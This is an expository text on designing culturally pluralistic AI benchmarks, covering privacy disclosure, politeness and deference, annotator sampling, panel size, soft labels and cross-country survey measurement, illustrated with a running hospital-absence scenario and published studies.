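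People were less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent sent the message than when a human did. In a follow-up analysis, recipients of news about a third person accepted the fully identifiable versions from an AI agent 13 to 15 percentage points less often, but accepted the more detailed anonymous versions 14 to 16 points more often. A benchmark with one version per scenario could therefore show that people trust AI agents either less or more than humans with such news, depending on which version its builder wrote.

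Differences between individuals can disappear in the same way. For news about others, people with a strong need for privacy accepted an estimated 15% of the fully identifiable versions, compared with 25% for people with a weak need. Both groups accepted about 72% of the anonymous versions.

Crossing two dimensions can produce messages that nobody would send. People who write about themselves from their own account are hardly anonymous, so for one scenario Guo and colleagues had to invent a second-hand version about "some Wikipedia editors". Identifiability doesn't work in the hospital scenario either, since the manager already knows who is absent. Detail does, and the votes might look like this (the third row is the original scenario and the others are invented to go with it):

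| What the reply reveals | Accept in country A (of 20) | Accept in country B (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague is away today | 20 | 20 |
| The colleague has a medical appointment | 18 | 13 |
| The colleague has a hospital appointment | 16 | 6 |
| The hospital department as well | 5 | 1 |

Going by these votes, most people in country B object to mentioning the hospital, but not to mentioning the colleague's health. An assistant that writes "medical appointment" has majority support in both countries, which the original yes-or-no item could not have shown.

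A rating scale also preserves more information than a yes or no, provided the builder labels it clearly. The midpoint of the five-point scale that Apthorpe and colleagues used means that the respondent is neutral. On Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' scale, 3 means that US citizens are probably split and 5 means that almost all of them would agree. An annotator who strongly agrees but knows that others disagree could give a 5 on a scale of personal agreement and a 3 on a scale of what citizens think. Combining the two ratings would confuse personal preference with beliefs about society.

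### Politeness and deference to rank

Scenarios about politeness need different blanks because how a reply comes across depends on who outranks whom, the speakers' ages, how well they know each other, and the language they are using. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) builds several of these factors into 10,800 dialogues in American English, Chinese and Korean. For each norm, a language model wrote a brief scenario, then expanded it to three to five sentences that specified the speakers' roles and emotions, the formality of the conversation, and the use of honorifics (forms of speech that mark respect for age or rank). The speakers could be peers or people of unequal standing.

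The dialogues are meant for training models and provide no score for deference. They can still help test writers because Hong and colleagues show how a reply can be inappropriate without being overtly impolite. In a Korean dialogue produced by an earlier method, one friend reassures another with "It's okay. Next time, let's be more careful." The line is courteous in translation, but the researchers find it too formal or moralistic between peers. In the version they prefer, the friend taps the other on the shoulder and admits to similar mistakes. The original line might sound natural from a manager to a trainee.

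The Persian custom of taarof, in which people ritually make and refuse offers, creates a sharper conflict. A guest may decline tea at first out of courtesy and expect the host to offer again. If the host replies "No problem!" and puts the kettle away, that is rude under taarof, though it would be polite where people take a refusal at face value. An annotator who doesn't know the custom would probably mark the reply as correct. The scenario therefore has to specify where the guest and host are and how well they know each other, and people who know the custom have to write the answer key.

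Judgments about politeness can also affect how annotators answer a question about disclosure. An annotator may reject "He's at the hospital" because it reveals too much, or because it is a curt way to write to a manager. To separate these reasons, the builder can write curt and courteous versions of a reply that discloses this information and of one that withholds it. Annotators then judge separately whether each of the four replies shares the right information and whether it addresses the manager respectfully.

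Varying the recipient's rank tests deference more directly. Suppose annotators accept the hospital disclosure to a director but reject it to a teammate who is arranging the same cover for the same shift. Both recipients have the same need for the information, so the annotators probably think a superior is owed a fuller explanation. This conclusion doesn't follow if the scenario also gives the director a practical reason that the teammate lacks.

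Some of these items don't work in translation. An English version of a Korean conversation, for example, can lose the honorifics that made a reply disrespectful. Generating the scenarios directly in Korean can also introduce errors. Hong and colleagues found that the language model's English scenarios were generally fluent, but its Korean and Chinese ones often had the wrong tone or incorrect honorifics, so they added a revision step based on examples that people had corrected by hand. The scenarios in all three languages also use the same 12 categories of norm, such as apologies, requests and respect, so a custom that fits none of them could be left out.

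### How selection sets the amount of disagreement

Benchmark builders usually end up with more scenarios than they need, and the rule they use to choose among them largely determines how much disagreement the benchmark contains. For example, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier benchmarks, including NormAd with its roughly 2,600 items, treat every norm as belonging to its source country. Their own benchmark, *SCOPEBENCH*, tests whether models can tell a universal norm, such as the ban on torture, from a specific one, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice.

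Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidate norms, and a norm was kept if at least two confirmed its proposed label. That left 3,323 norms. The votes were unanimous for 97.4% of those and split for the other 85.

This near-unanimity says little about how far people agree in general. The annotators voted on whether a norm was universal or specific, and not on whether they accepted it. They also saw the proposed label and the norm's source before voting, which may have encouraged them to go along. When two other people labeled 100 of the retained norms from scratch, half of them universal and half specific, their Cohen's kappa was 0.78. If each of them called about half of the norms universal, that corresponds to raw agreement of

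0.5 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.89

or 89%. On the same half-and-half mix, two of the original annotators would have agreed about 97% of the time. The second pair had different backgrounds as well as less information, so the proposed labels may not explain the whole difference.

It is also unclear how much annotators disagreed about the 1,022 discarded norms. Liang and colleagues describe them as cases that three annotators could not resolve, but three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so at least two annotators must have rejected each norm's proposed label. All three may have rejected some of the labels, which would mean they unanimously agreed on the opposite label. Other researchers can't check because the released votes cover only the norms that were kept.

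In a sample of the discarded norms, the borderline cases were mostly about hospitality, respect within the family and religious rules about food. The researchers consider it an advantage to remove these cases, because a norm that combines a universal value with a local way of expressing it is neither clearly universal nor clearly specific. Removing them is reasonable when testing that distinction, but it would exclude much of what a test of politeness and deference should cover.

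Filtering can also make two countries look more alike than they were. In *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an AI model described the social norms in short clips from American and Chinese television, and three annotators from the relevant culture corrected each description. Before filtering, all three agreed on 54.0% of the American items and only 14.2% of the Chinese ones, but the finished benchmark has 273 American items and 269 Chinese ones. About 71 of the 500 Chinese items were unanimous, so roughly 200 of the 269 must have been included after the first three annotators disagreed and two more people voted.

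Once annotators agreed on which norm was at stake, their agreement on whether the character followed it was similar in the two countries, so the low Chinese figure doesn't show that Chinese viewers disagree more about norms. To count as agreeing, annotators had to give the same context, category, subject and norm, as well as the same verdict on whether a character followed it. The AI's descriptions of the Chinese clips were also worse, and three people correcting a poor description may well correct it differently. Annotators changed 42 to 53% of the fields for the Chinese shows, depending on the show, compared with 18 to 26% for the American shows.

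The choice of clips affects the scores too. Characters follow the norm in 82.9% of the Chinese items in the benchmark and 63.7% of the American ones. A model that always answers "follows the norm" would therefore score about 19 points higher on the Chinese items with no knowledge of either culture.

The hospital scenario stays in the dataset only if the builder filters before combining the countries' votes. Across both countries, 22 of 40 annotators (55%) accept the disclosure, so a rule requiring two-thirds agreement removes the scenario. Applied to each country separately, the same rule keeps it, because 80% of annotators in country A accept the disclosure and 70% in country B reject it. Filtering the combined votes therefore removes the kind of scenario that a comparison between countries needs.

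Unanimity among a few people is also weak evidence of consensus. If a share p of a population accepts an act, three annotators drawn at random all give the same answer with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³

In country A, where p = 0.80, the probability that all three annotators agree is 0.52, so a norm that a fifth of the population rejects would pass a unanimity test about half the time. In country B, where p = 0.30, the probability is 0.37, and in about 3% of draws all three annotators would accept a disclosure that most of the country rejects.

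Some benchmark builders want items that divide annotators, and PluriHarms deliberately selects borderline ones. A benchmark can also keep such items and define a suitable response to them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, for example, marked disputed pairs as "unsure" and gave an assistant credit for asking the user. The number of unsure pairs depended heavily on the rule for combining ratings. Requiring all eight annotators to choose the same end of the scale gave 16 necessary pairs and 386 unsure ones, while averaging the same ratings gave 76 and 156. The published counts add up to 742 pairs, although the design has only 714.

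## Choosing whom to ask and how many

The soft label of 0.30 for country B is an estimate, and it can be wrong because the builder asked too few people or the wrong people. Recruiting more annotators in the same way helps only with the first problem.

### From a population to a sample

"People in country B" is too vague to recruit from. It could mean citizens, residents or office workers, and these groups may treat a colleague's medical news differently. For an assistant that drafts work email, the best target population is probably everyone who works in an office there, including immigrants.

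In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known chance of selection, as when researchers draw names at random from a register. Such a sample is the best basis for claiming that, say, 30% of a population accepts a disclosure, provided that most of the people selected take part or the researchers can correct for those who don't. Probability sampling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use weaker samples; even a survey of everyday norms in 90 societies used student samples.

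For a quota sample, the builder decides how many people of each age, gender or region to recruit, then fills those places with volunteers. The sample matches the population on the chosen characteristics but not necessarily on others. With crowd workers and no quotas, the builder gets whoever accepts the job.

Suppose a third of the office workers in country B are under 40 and 60% of them accept the hospital disclosure, compared with 15% of older workers. The true share is

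(1/3) × 0.60 + (2/3) × 0.15 = 0.30

A crowd that is 80% under 40 would average 0.51, which would make "acceptable" the majority answer. Adding a thousand workers from the same crowd would only make the builder more confident in the wrong answer.

Equal numbers from each age group would give 0.375, which is also wrong for the population, but the builder can correct it by weighting each group by its share of the population. Equal groups are useful for comparing groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States rate 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and planned equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Those removed included six of the 29 Black annotators but none of the 22 Latino annotators, so a builder who needs balanced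 groups should recruit extra people in each.

Quotas can also fail during recruitment. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to judge whether social media comments were offensive. They wanted at least 15% of participants in each region to be 50 or older, but reached only 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 13% in Latin America. Participants also had to read and write English well, and the recruitment platform's reach influenced the choice of countries. The ratings from China, for example, represent English-speaking members of an online panel better than they represent the Chinese population.

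A few cultural experts who know taarof can tell a test builder that the host should offer tea again, and can spot a scenario that no Iranian would find believable. But they can't say what share of Iranians would mind if the host didn't offer again. In DICES, the safety experts' label differed from the majority of ordinary annotators on 34% of conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. This doesn't show that either group was wrong, since the experts also write the rating guidelines and may have been applying a policy, but expert labels are a poor substitute for a survey of the public.

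### How much cultural background matters

Builders have little data to help them decide which characteristics need quotas. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, presented at ICML, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both annotators' demographics and where they come from. Only eight qualified, including DICES and D3CODE, although a search of major conferences alone had produced 1,062 candidates.

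The researchers assigned each annotator to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. They then modelled the rating that annotator i gives item j as

H_ij = β_0 + β_C · C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where β_0 is a baseline, C_i is the annotator's zone, u_i their personal tendency to rate high or low, v_j the item's tendency to attract high or low ratings, and ε_ij whatever remains. If zones matter, including them should leave less variation in u_i.

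Zones improved the predictions by only about 5% on average, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity together. They still helped in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics. The average falls to about 3% without one dataset of AI-generated images, where the improvement was 18%. Annotators from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so part of the effect may come from the images.

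So most of the stable differences between annotators are between people from the same zone. In D3CODE, too, chance-corrected agreement was not much higher within regions (0.09 to 0.14) than between a region and the rest (0.09 to 0.11). The gap was largest for Sub-Saharan Africa, with 0.14 inside the region and 0.10 across regions, while people in the region that includes China agreed with outsiders as much as with each other. Annotators in one cluster with similar moral values agreed with each other more than people in any region did, at 0.18.

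Politics can matter too, and builders seldom set quotas for it. In Ali and colleagues' study, conservatives rated the same AI replies about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of the DICES ratings, also found that the effects of ethnicity, gender and age depend on one another. If such characteristics form 12 combinations, twenty annotators per country are too few to put even two people in each.

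A small average effect can still change the answer on close items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. For each quadrant q they estimated U_q, the probability that a majority there considers the item unsafe, and multiplied it by the probability that every other quadrant disagrees:

S_q = U_q × Π (1 − U_r), over all other quadrants r

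Items with S_q above 0.5 made up roughly 10% of most datasets. In the part of DICES that people in the United States and India rated, 130 of 990 conversations passed that threshold, and 107 of those were judged unsafe only by raters from the quadrant that includes India. An annotator pool without Indians would probably have marked most of the 107 as safe.

The 10% figure is probably too high, because chance can produce such items. Suppose two quadrants hold the same views, with 30% of people in each considering an item unsafe, and three annotators from each quadrant judge it. The formula then flags the item in about 17% of draws. Most items had more than the study's minimum of three annotators, which makes false alarms rarer unless opinion is almost evenly split. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. Judgments about etiquette or disclosure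 at work may depend more on culture, but these datasets cover only safety ratings.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruitment quotas for cultural background as well as demographics. As a proxy for cultural background, they prefer country of birth or longest residence to nationality, since people with several passports may report whichever one pays best on a crowd-work platform. Bazaid and Zubiaga are stricter and require nationality, birthplace and residence to match, which excludes migrants.

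### How often a small panel gets it wrong

Even a perfectly random sample makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of a population accepts an act and a builder draws five people at random. The number who accept follows the binomial distribution:

P(k accept) = C(5, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five.

| Number who accept | Share in the sample | Probability | Distance from 0.60 |
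|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.010 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.230 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.346 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.259 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.4 |

The sample has the wrong majority if two or fewer people accept, which happens with probability 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317. With 25 annotators, the probability of a wrong majority is about 0.15.

Weighting each distance by its probability and summing gives 0.166, the average distance between the five-person share and the true share. A model that predicted the true 60% would therefore miss the soft label by 0.166 on average. For larger panels of n people, the average distance is close to √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)), so halving it takes four times as many annotators.

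Identifying the majority view takes fewer annotators when opinion is lopsided. If 30% of people in country B accept the hospital disclosure, five annotators produce the wrong majority 16% of the time, while 20 do so only about 2% of the time and tie another 3%.

Comparing countries takes more people than finding the majority in each. The standard error of the gap between countries A and B is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.136

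so the 95% margin around the 50-point gap is about 27 points either way. That is enough to show that the countries differ, but not by how much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points on a single scenario, say 55% against 65%, a builder needs about 370 annotators in each country.

Small panels can also make cultures appear to disagree when they don't. Davani and colleagues collected at least three labels per region for each comment, and they list comments that split the eight regions four against four. If 60% of people in every region found a comment offensive, and three annotators were drawn at random from each region, at least one region's majority would differ from the others in 97% of draws, and the regions would split evenly in 19%. Some of the listed comments may reflect real differences, but three labels per region are too few to establish that.

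### The limit on scores

Annotator sampling therefore limits how well any model can score. If every scenario in a benchmark divides the population 60 to 40 and has five annotators, a model that always knows the true majority will match the gold label only 68% of the time on average. If half of the scenarios divide people 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, the limit is

(0.683 + 0.991) / 2 = 0.84

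A developer who sees 84% on this benchmark may spend months trying to fix the remaining 16%, though there is nothing left to fix. If a model scores well above the limit, then barring luck, it has probably learned something about these particular votes, perhaps because the answer key was in its training data.

The builder doesn't know the true shares, but can estimate the limit from the votes. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of community judgments on 32,000 real-life ethical anecdotes, does this by estimating the score of an imaginary "oracle" that knows how opinion divides on each anecdote. In three simulations with three annotators per item, the estimate was off by between 1.1% and 3.1%. Builders should publish the estimated limit next to models' scores, because a score of 80% is near the best possible when the limit is 84% but well below it when the limit is 99%.

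### More scenarios or more annotators

A builder with a fixed budget has to trade the number of scenarios, N, against the number of annotators per scenario, K. The 720 judgments per country in the hospital design could be divided in any of these ways (the last two columns are for a scenario that 60% of people accept):

| Annotators per scenario | Scenarios | Chance of wrong majority | Average error in the share |
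|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 48 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 28 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Which row is best depends on the metric. Take the simplest one, the average acceptance rate over all scenarios. If P people share the work equally, its variance is approximately

σ²_scenario / N + σ²_person / P + σ²_rest / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the last term stays the same however the builder divides the budget. More scenarios reduce the first term and more people reduce the second. Asking more people about the same scenario has no benefit of its own here, because errors on different scenarios tend to cancel out. Larger panels are needed when the metric is the distance between a model's estimate and the soft label, because overestimates and underestimates both count as error and don't cancel.

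Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested this trade-off by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to real datasets and generated answers from human annotators and from two AI models, one that answers just as people do and one with some noise added. Then they looked for the smallest budget that could reliably tell the two models apart. The table gives that budget and, in brackets, the number of annotators per item that separated them most clearly:

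| Data | Majority accuracy | Distance between shares |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Majority accuracy usually worked best with one or two annotators per item, while the distance between shares worked best with dozens or hundreds. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion for rating scales in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, finding that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics.

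These figures don't translate directly into a benchmark design. With 140 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 annotations allows only seven items. That may be enough to separate two simulated models, but not to cover disclosure, politeness and deference. The simulated models also answered each item as many times as the human panel did, unlike models in most benchmarks. And when the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, the best panel size for the distance metric fell to between one and ten people. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) more modestly recommends adding items to measure agreement with the majority, and using more than ten annotators per item to capture the range of opinion.

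Some evidence more generally favours adding items over adding ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once ranked AI systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested predicting a panel's votes from a few of them. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The second extra vote on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. Neither result contradicts the simulations. A ranking of systems depends on averages, and the ranking study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test a panel of 20.

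The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also assume that each item gets a new set of annotators. In practice, the same people judge many items, and a lenient annotator is lenient throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked who gave which answer. For the toxic comments, which the original annotators had judged in batches of 20, the budget needed for majority accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For DICES, the best panel size for a distance metric rose from 40 to 100.

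A builder can reduce the effect of differences between annotators (the σ²_person term) without buying more judgments. Having 60 people judge 12 hospital scenarios each costs the same as having 20 people judge all 36, but with 60 people, one unusually secretive annotator affects a third as many answers. The builder should record each answer under an annotator code, because nobody can estimate this effect from totals that don't show who gave which answer.

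The builder of a benchmark that reports both metrics can also divide the budget unevenly. With the same 720 judgments, the builder could ask five people about each of 84 scenarios and 25 people about each of 12 others. Knowing in advance where cultures disagree would help in choosing the 12. Saakyan and colleagues trained a language model to pick out culturally sensitive items from a set in which half were sensitive. The model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Flagging every item would score about 0.67. Because the gain is small, a pilot with a few annotators from each country may be a better guide.

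## Surveying privacy and everyday norms across countries

A pilot can show that annotators in two countries vote differently, but not why. In the hospital scenario, 80% of annotators in country A and 30% in country B accept the disclosure, a gap too large to be due to chance. The two countries may still share the same norms if the two groups read different questions, used the answer scale differently or came from different parts of society.

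### When answers differ but norms don't

Translation is the most obvious risk. If the word for "acceptable" in one country's language is closer to "commendable", people there will reject disclosures that they would actually tolerate. Survey researchers often ask a second translator to translate the text back into the original language, then compare the two versions. That catches mistranslations but can miss differences in tone, so it also helps to test the questions on people in each country. For the eight-country survey in *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (2017), Li, Kobsa and colleagues developed the questions in interviews and focus groups with 76 people, hired professional translators who were native speakers, and ran a pilot in each country to check that the translations had kept the meaning.

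Some concepts have no exact equivalent word in other languages. *Regional Differences in Information Privacy Concerns After the Facebook-Cambridge Analytica Data Scandal* (González-Pizarro, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found no exact counterpart of the English "privacy" in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese or Russian. Speakers of these languages still have a sense of privacy, but the question "How worried are you about your privacy?" may cover different things for them than for English speakers. Asking whether an assistant may tell a manager about a hospital appointment avoids the problem because it doesn't use the word "privacy".

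People also have habits in using an answer scale, whatever the question. Some choose the ends, some stay near the middle, and some agree with whatever the question proposes. These habits are known as response styles, and they can be more common in one country than in another. If a share a of respondents always say yes, and a share p of the rest accept the disclosure, the share of yes answers is

a + (1 − a)p

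Suppose p is 0.30 in both countries. If 14% of people in country A always say yes, the share of yes answers there rises to 0.40, which looks like a modest difference in norms. For the share to reach 0.80, 71% of them would have to always say yes, so always saying yes is unlikely to explain the hospital votes on its own.

The builder can measure the habit of saying yes to either wording by asking half of the annotators whether the disclosure is acceptable and the other half whether it is unacceptable. The two shares of yes answers add up to 1 if no one has this habit, and to 1 + a if a share a of annotators has it.

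A gap between countries can also come from differences in who was sampled. If the builder recruits students in country A and office workers in country B, the gap in their votes may reflect age and work experience more than nationality.

### Testing for measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who hold the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Testing for it requires several questions about one attitude. For example, annotators could rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it is to tell a manager about a colleague's illness, divorce, debts or job interview. The usual model for the rating that person i in country c gives item j is

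x_ijc = τ_jc + λ_jc η_ic + ε_ijc

where η_ic is the person's underlying tolerance of such disclosures, λ_jc is how strongly the item reflects that tolerance, τ_jc is the average rating from people whose tolerance is 0, and ε_ijc is whatever remains.

Researchers fit this model to all the countries together, then require more and more of it to be the same everywhere:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What the builder can then compare |
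|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the attitude | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The strengths λ as well | Relationships, such as whether tolerance falls with age |
| Scalar | The baselines τ as well | Country averages |

A level fails if the model fits the data noticeably worse after that step. A common rule of thumb is to reject the step if the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, falls by more than 0.01.

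The baselines matter because a country's average depends on them. Suppose average tolerance is the same in countries A and B, but a poor translation lowers the baseline for the question about illness from 3.5 to 2.9 in country B. The averages for that question will then differ by 0.6 points. The test can detect this because the other three questions show no such gap. But if the translation lowers all four baselines equally, the results will look the same as if country B were less tolerant, so two countries can pass the test even when their averages aren't comparable.

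One or two items often cause a failure. The builder can fix the translation of those items and ask them again, or let their baselines differ between countries and compare countries on the remaining items, which is called partial invariance. If most baselines differ but the strengths don't, the builder can't use country averages, but can still check whether tolerance is related to age or experience in the same way in each country.

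A benchmark with a single question per scenario can't be tested like this, but it can include a scenario that everyone should judge alike. All 40 annotators accept a reply that says only that the colleague is away. If this reply gets an average rating of 4.8 in country A and 4.2 in country B, annotators in country B probably avoid the top of the scale. Some researchers correct for such habits by subtracting each country's average rating from all its answers, but this also removes any real difference in how permissive the countries are overall.

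### General concern and specific disclosures

Survey results conflict on whether privacy concern differs between countries. González-Pizarro and colleagues summarise three surveys of general privacy concern. Cho and colleagues (2009) surveyed 1,261 people in Seoul, Singapore, Bangalore, Sydney and New York, and found more concern in individualistic countries, where people mainly look after themselves and their immediate families. Bellman and colleagues (2004) surveyed 534 people from 38 countries and found that those from individualistic countries were more concerned about improper access to their data and its reuse without permission. But Huang and Bashir (2016) found no regional differences among 226 English-speaking crowd workers from Africa, Asia, Latin America, North America and the two halves of Europe.

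Huang and Bashir couldn't tell whether the regions were really alike or their study was too weak to detect a difference. If the 226 people were spread evenly, each region had about 38. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, which is large for an attitude survey. With about 250 people per city, Cho and colleagues had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Huang and Bashir's null result therefore rules out very large regional differences but not moderate ones.

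Studies disagree about the direction of the effects, so larger samples wouldn't settle everything. Bauer, Schmid and Strauss (2018), in *An Open Model for Researching the Role of Culture in Online Self-Disclosure*, cite studies that found people in countries that accept unequal power were more worried about privacy, and another that argued they are less worried. They also point out that most work compares only two cultures and that many studies use small samples of students or similar groups. Reviewers also disagree about what Bellman and colleagues found. Li and colleagues summarise those results as showing less concern in individualistic countries, the opposite of the account above.

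Question wording probably explains some of the conflict. General scales use statements such as "I am concerned that online companies are collecting too much information about me", which don't specify who gets the information or why. Suppose 70% of people in one country accept data collection by a company they pay and 30% accept it by their employer, and the figures are reversed in another country. Average acceptance is 50% in both, so a general question might show no difference, even though the countries differ by 40 points on each specific question.

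*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, using both general questions and specific scenarios. On average, the users reported privacy concerns about their conversations. Each then judged 30 scenarios in which someone shared those conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing seem more appropriate, but the recipient, purpose and destination country had no detectable effect. The general questions alone would not have revealed which conditions made sharing seem more appropriate.

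Li and colleagues used quotas for age and gender to survey 9,625 people in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote 192 specific scenarios that varied what data was collected, how, by whom, for what purpose and with what benefit to the person. Each participant judged whether six of them were acceptable, giving about 38 judgments per scenario in each country.

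The details of data collection and use affected acceptance more in some cultures than in others. The researchers estimated that using data to make automated decisions for people, rather than as agreed, lowered the odds of acceptance by 89% in the United States and 51% in China. If half of the people in each country accepted the agreed use, about 10% of Americans and 33% of Chinese would accept the automated decisions. Having an employer collect the data, rather than a company that offers free services, lowered the odds by 24% in the United States and 5% in China. These estimates come from a formula based on each country's score for individualism, so any two countries with the same score would get the same estimates.

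Yet information about culture barely helped to predict individual answers. Adding it to demographics, attitudes and the details of the scenario raised accuracy from 76.16% to 76.80%, and it lowered accuracy with two of the other prediction methods the researchers tried. Countries could still differ substantially, because accuracy improves only when the extra information changes the best guess. If 80% of people in one country reject a disclosure and 60% in another do, the best guess is "reject" in both, so knowing the country doesn't improve accuracy despite the 20-point gap.

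A few other surveys support the case for asking about specific disclosures. Liu (2021) cites an international study by Huang and Bashir, possibly a separate one, that did find cultural differences in what information people prefer to share. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, used scenarios based on contextual integrity in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and ran the survey twice because attitudes may shift when an issue is in the news. General scales still have some use. Engström, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18,046 adults in 57 countries about norms for revealing things about oneself online, and found that their measure was significantly associated with two established scales of privacy concern.

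Behaviour is even harder to predict from culture. In *Privacy protection and self-disclosure across societies*, Liang, Shen and Fu examined 3.3 million Twitter accounts from more than 100 societies and found considerable differences in privacy settings and in how many users revealed their location. But they found no direct relationship between a society's cultural values and how much its users disclosed.

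People in different countries may also judge a disclosure differently because they hold different factual beliefs. For *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions*, Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022) asked 12,351 people in 12 countries, about 1,000 in each, whether they agreed with true and false statements about topics such as encryption and passwords. Country of residence predicted false beliefs better than any other factor in the study. Someone who wrongly believes that other people can read an encrypted message in transit may object to sending medical news that way, even if they share the norms of someone who accepts it.

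Many participants in that survey neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty. Some people may also tend to choose the midpoint regardless of the question. Herbert and colleagues offered a separate option for people who didn't understand a statement, and a norm survey could also offer "it depends" or "I don't know".

### How private is a text?

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, whose 677 participants came from 45 countries, shows how regional comparisons can go wrong when some samples are tiny. Each person rated 20 of the 250 texts, which included emails, reviews and posts about mental health, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Agreement across everyone, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39. (As with kappa, 0 means no more agreement than chance.) The results by continent were:

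| Continent | People | Ratings per text (approx.) | Agreement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 69 | 5.5 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| Europe | 287 | 23 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Oceania | 24 | 1.9 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| South America | 26 | 2.1 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| Asia | 35 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Africa | 236 | 19 | 0.31 | 2.4 |

Alpha can use only texts with at least two ratings. Oceania averages fewer than two ratings per text, so its figure must exclude many of the texts and depends on a handful of people for the rest. The samples from South America and Asia aren't much better, and 35 people can't represent a continent as varied as Asia. The researchers caution that the figures for the smaller groups may be unreliable.

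The difference between Europe and Africa rests on far more data. African participants disagreed more with one another, although the average privacy ratings were equal in the two regions. This may be partly because African participants distinguished less sharply between kinds of text. Their averages for the ten sources of text ranged from 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 1.4 to 3.3 in Europe and 1.4 to 3.5 in North America. Alpha falls when raters separate the texts less, even if individuals differ no more from one another. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale could have this effect, and so could real differences among the many African societies that the table combines.

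Participants also understood "private" in different ways. When asked for their reasons, some said they rated a text as harmless whenever nobody could identify the writer, while others judged by topic and considered mental health private in itself. All of them had passed a screening for fluent English, so fluency in the same language doesn't guarantee that people understand the word the same way. The survey also didn't specify who would read each text, although the recipient is essential to judging privacy under the theory of contextual integrity.

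### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which asked about specific behaviours in specific situations rather than abstract concepts such as privacy. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying, eating and flirting, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview, a library and a party. From July 2023 to May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies each rated about 33 of the 150 combinations, chosen at random, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, with no neutral midpoint. An average of 54 people per society rated each combination, though some combinations had only one rater in a society.

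Local researchers helped adapt the survey and reported behaviours that made no sense in their society. Some had to leave out questions to satisfy ethics committees. The Saudi version omitted kissing and the Kuwaiti version omitted both kissing and flirting, so the data lack some of the answers that might have differed most from those in other countries.

The samples were not representative. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which later used the data to test language models, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) put the average student share at 70% and the average age at 28. To check whether such samples can still represent their societies, they compared the survey's answers about values with those from nationally representative surveys. Across societies, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.73 for views on personal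 freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God.

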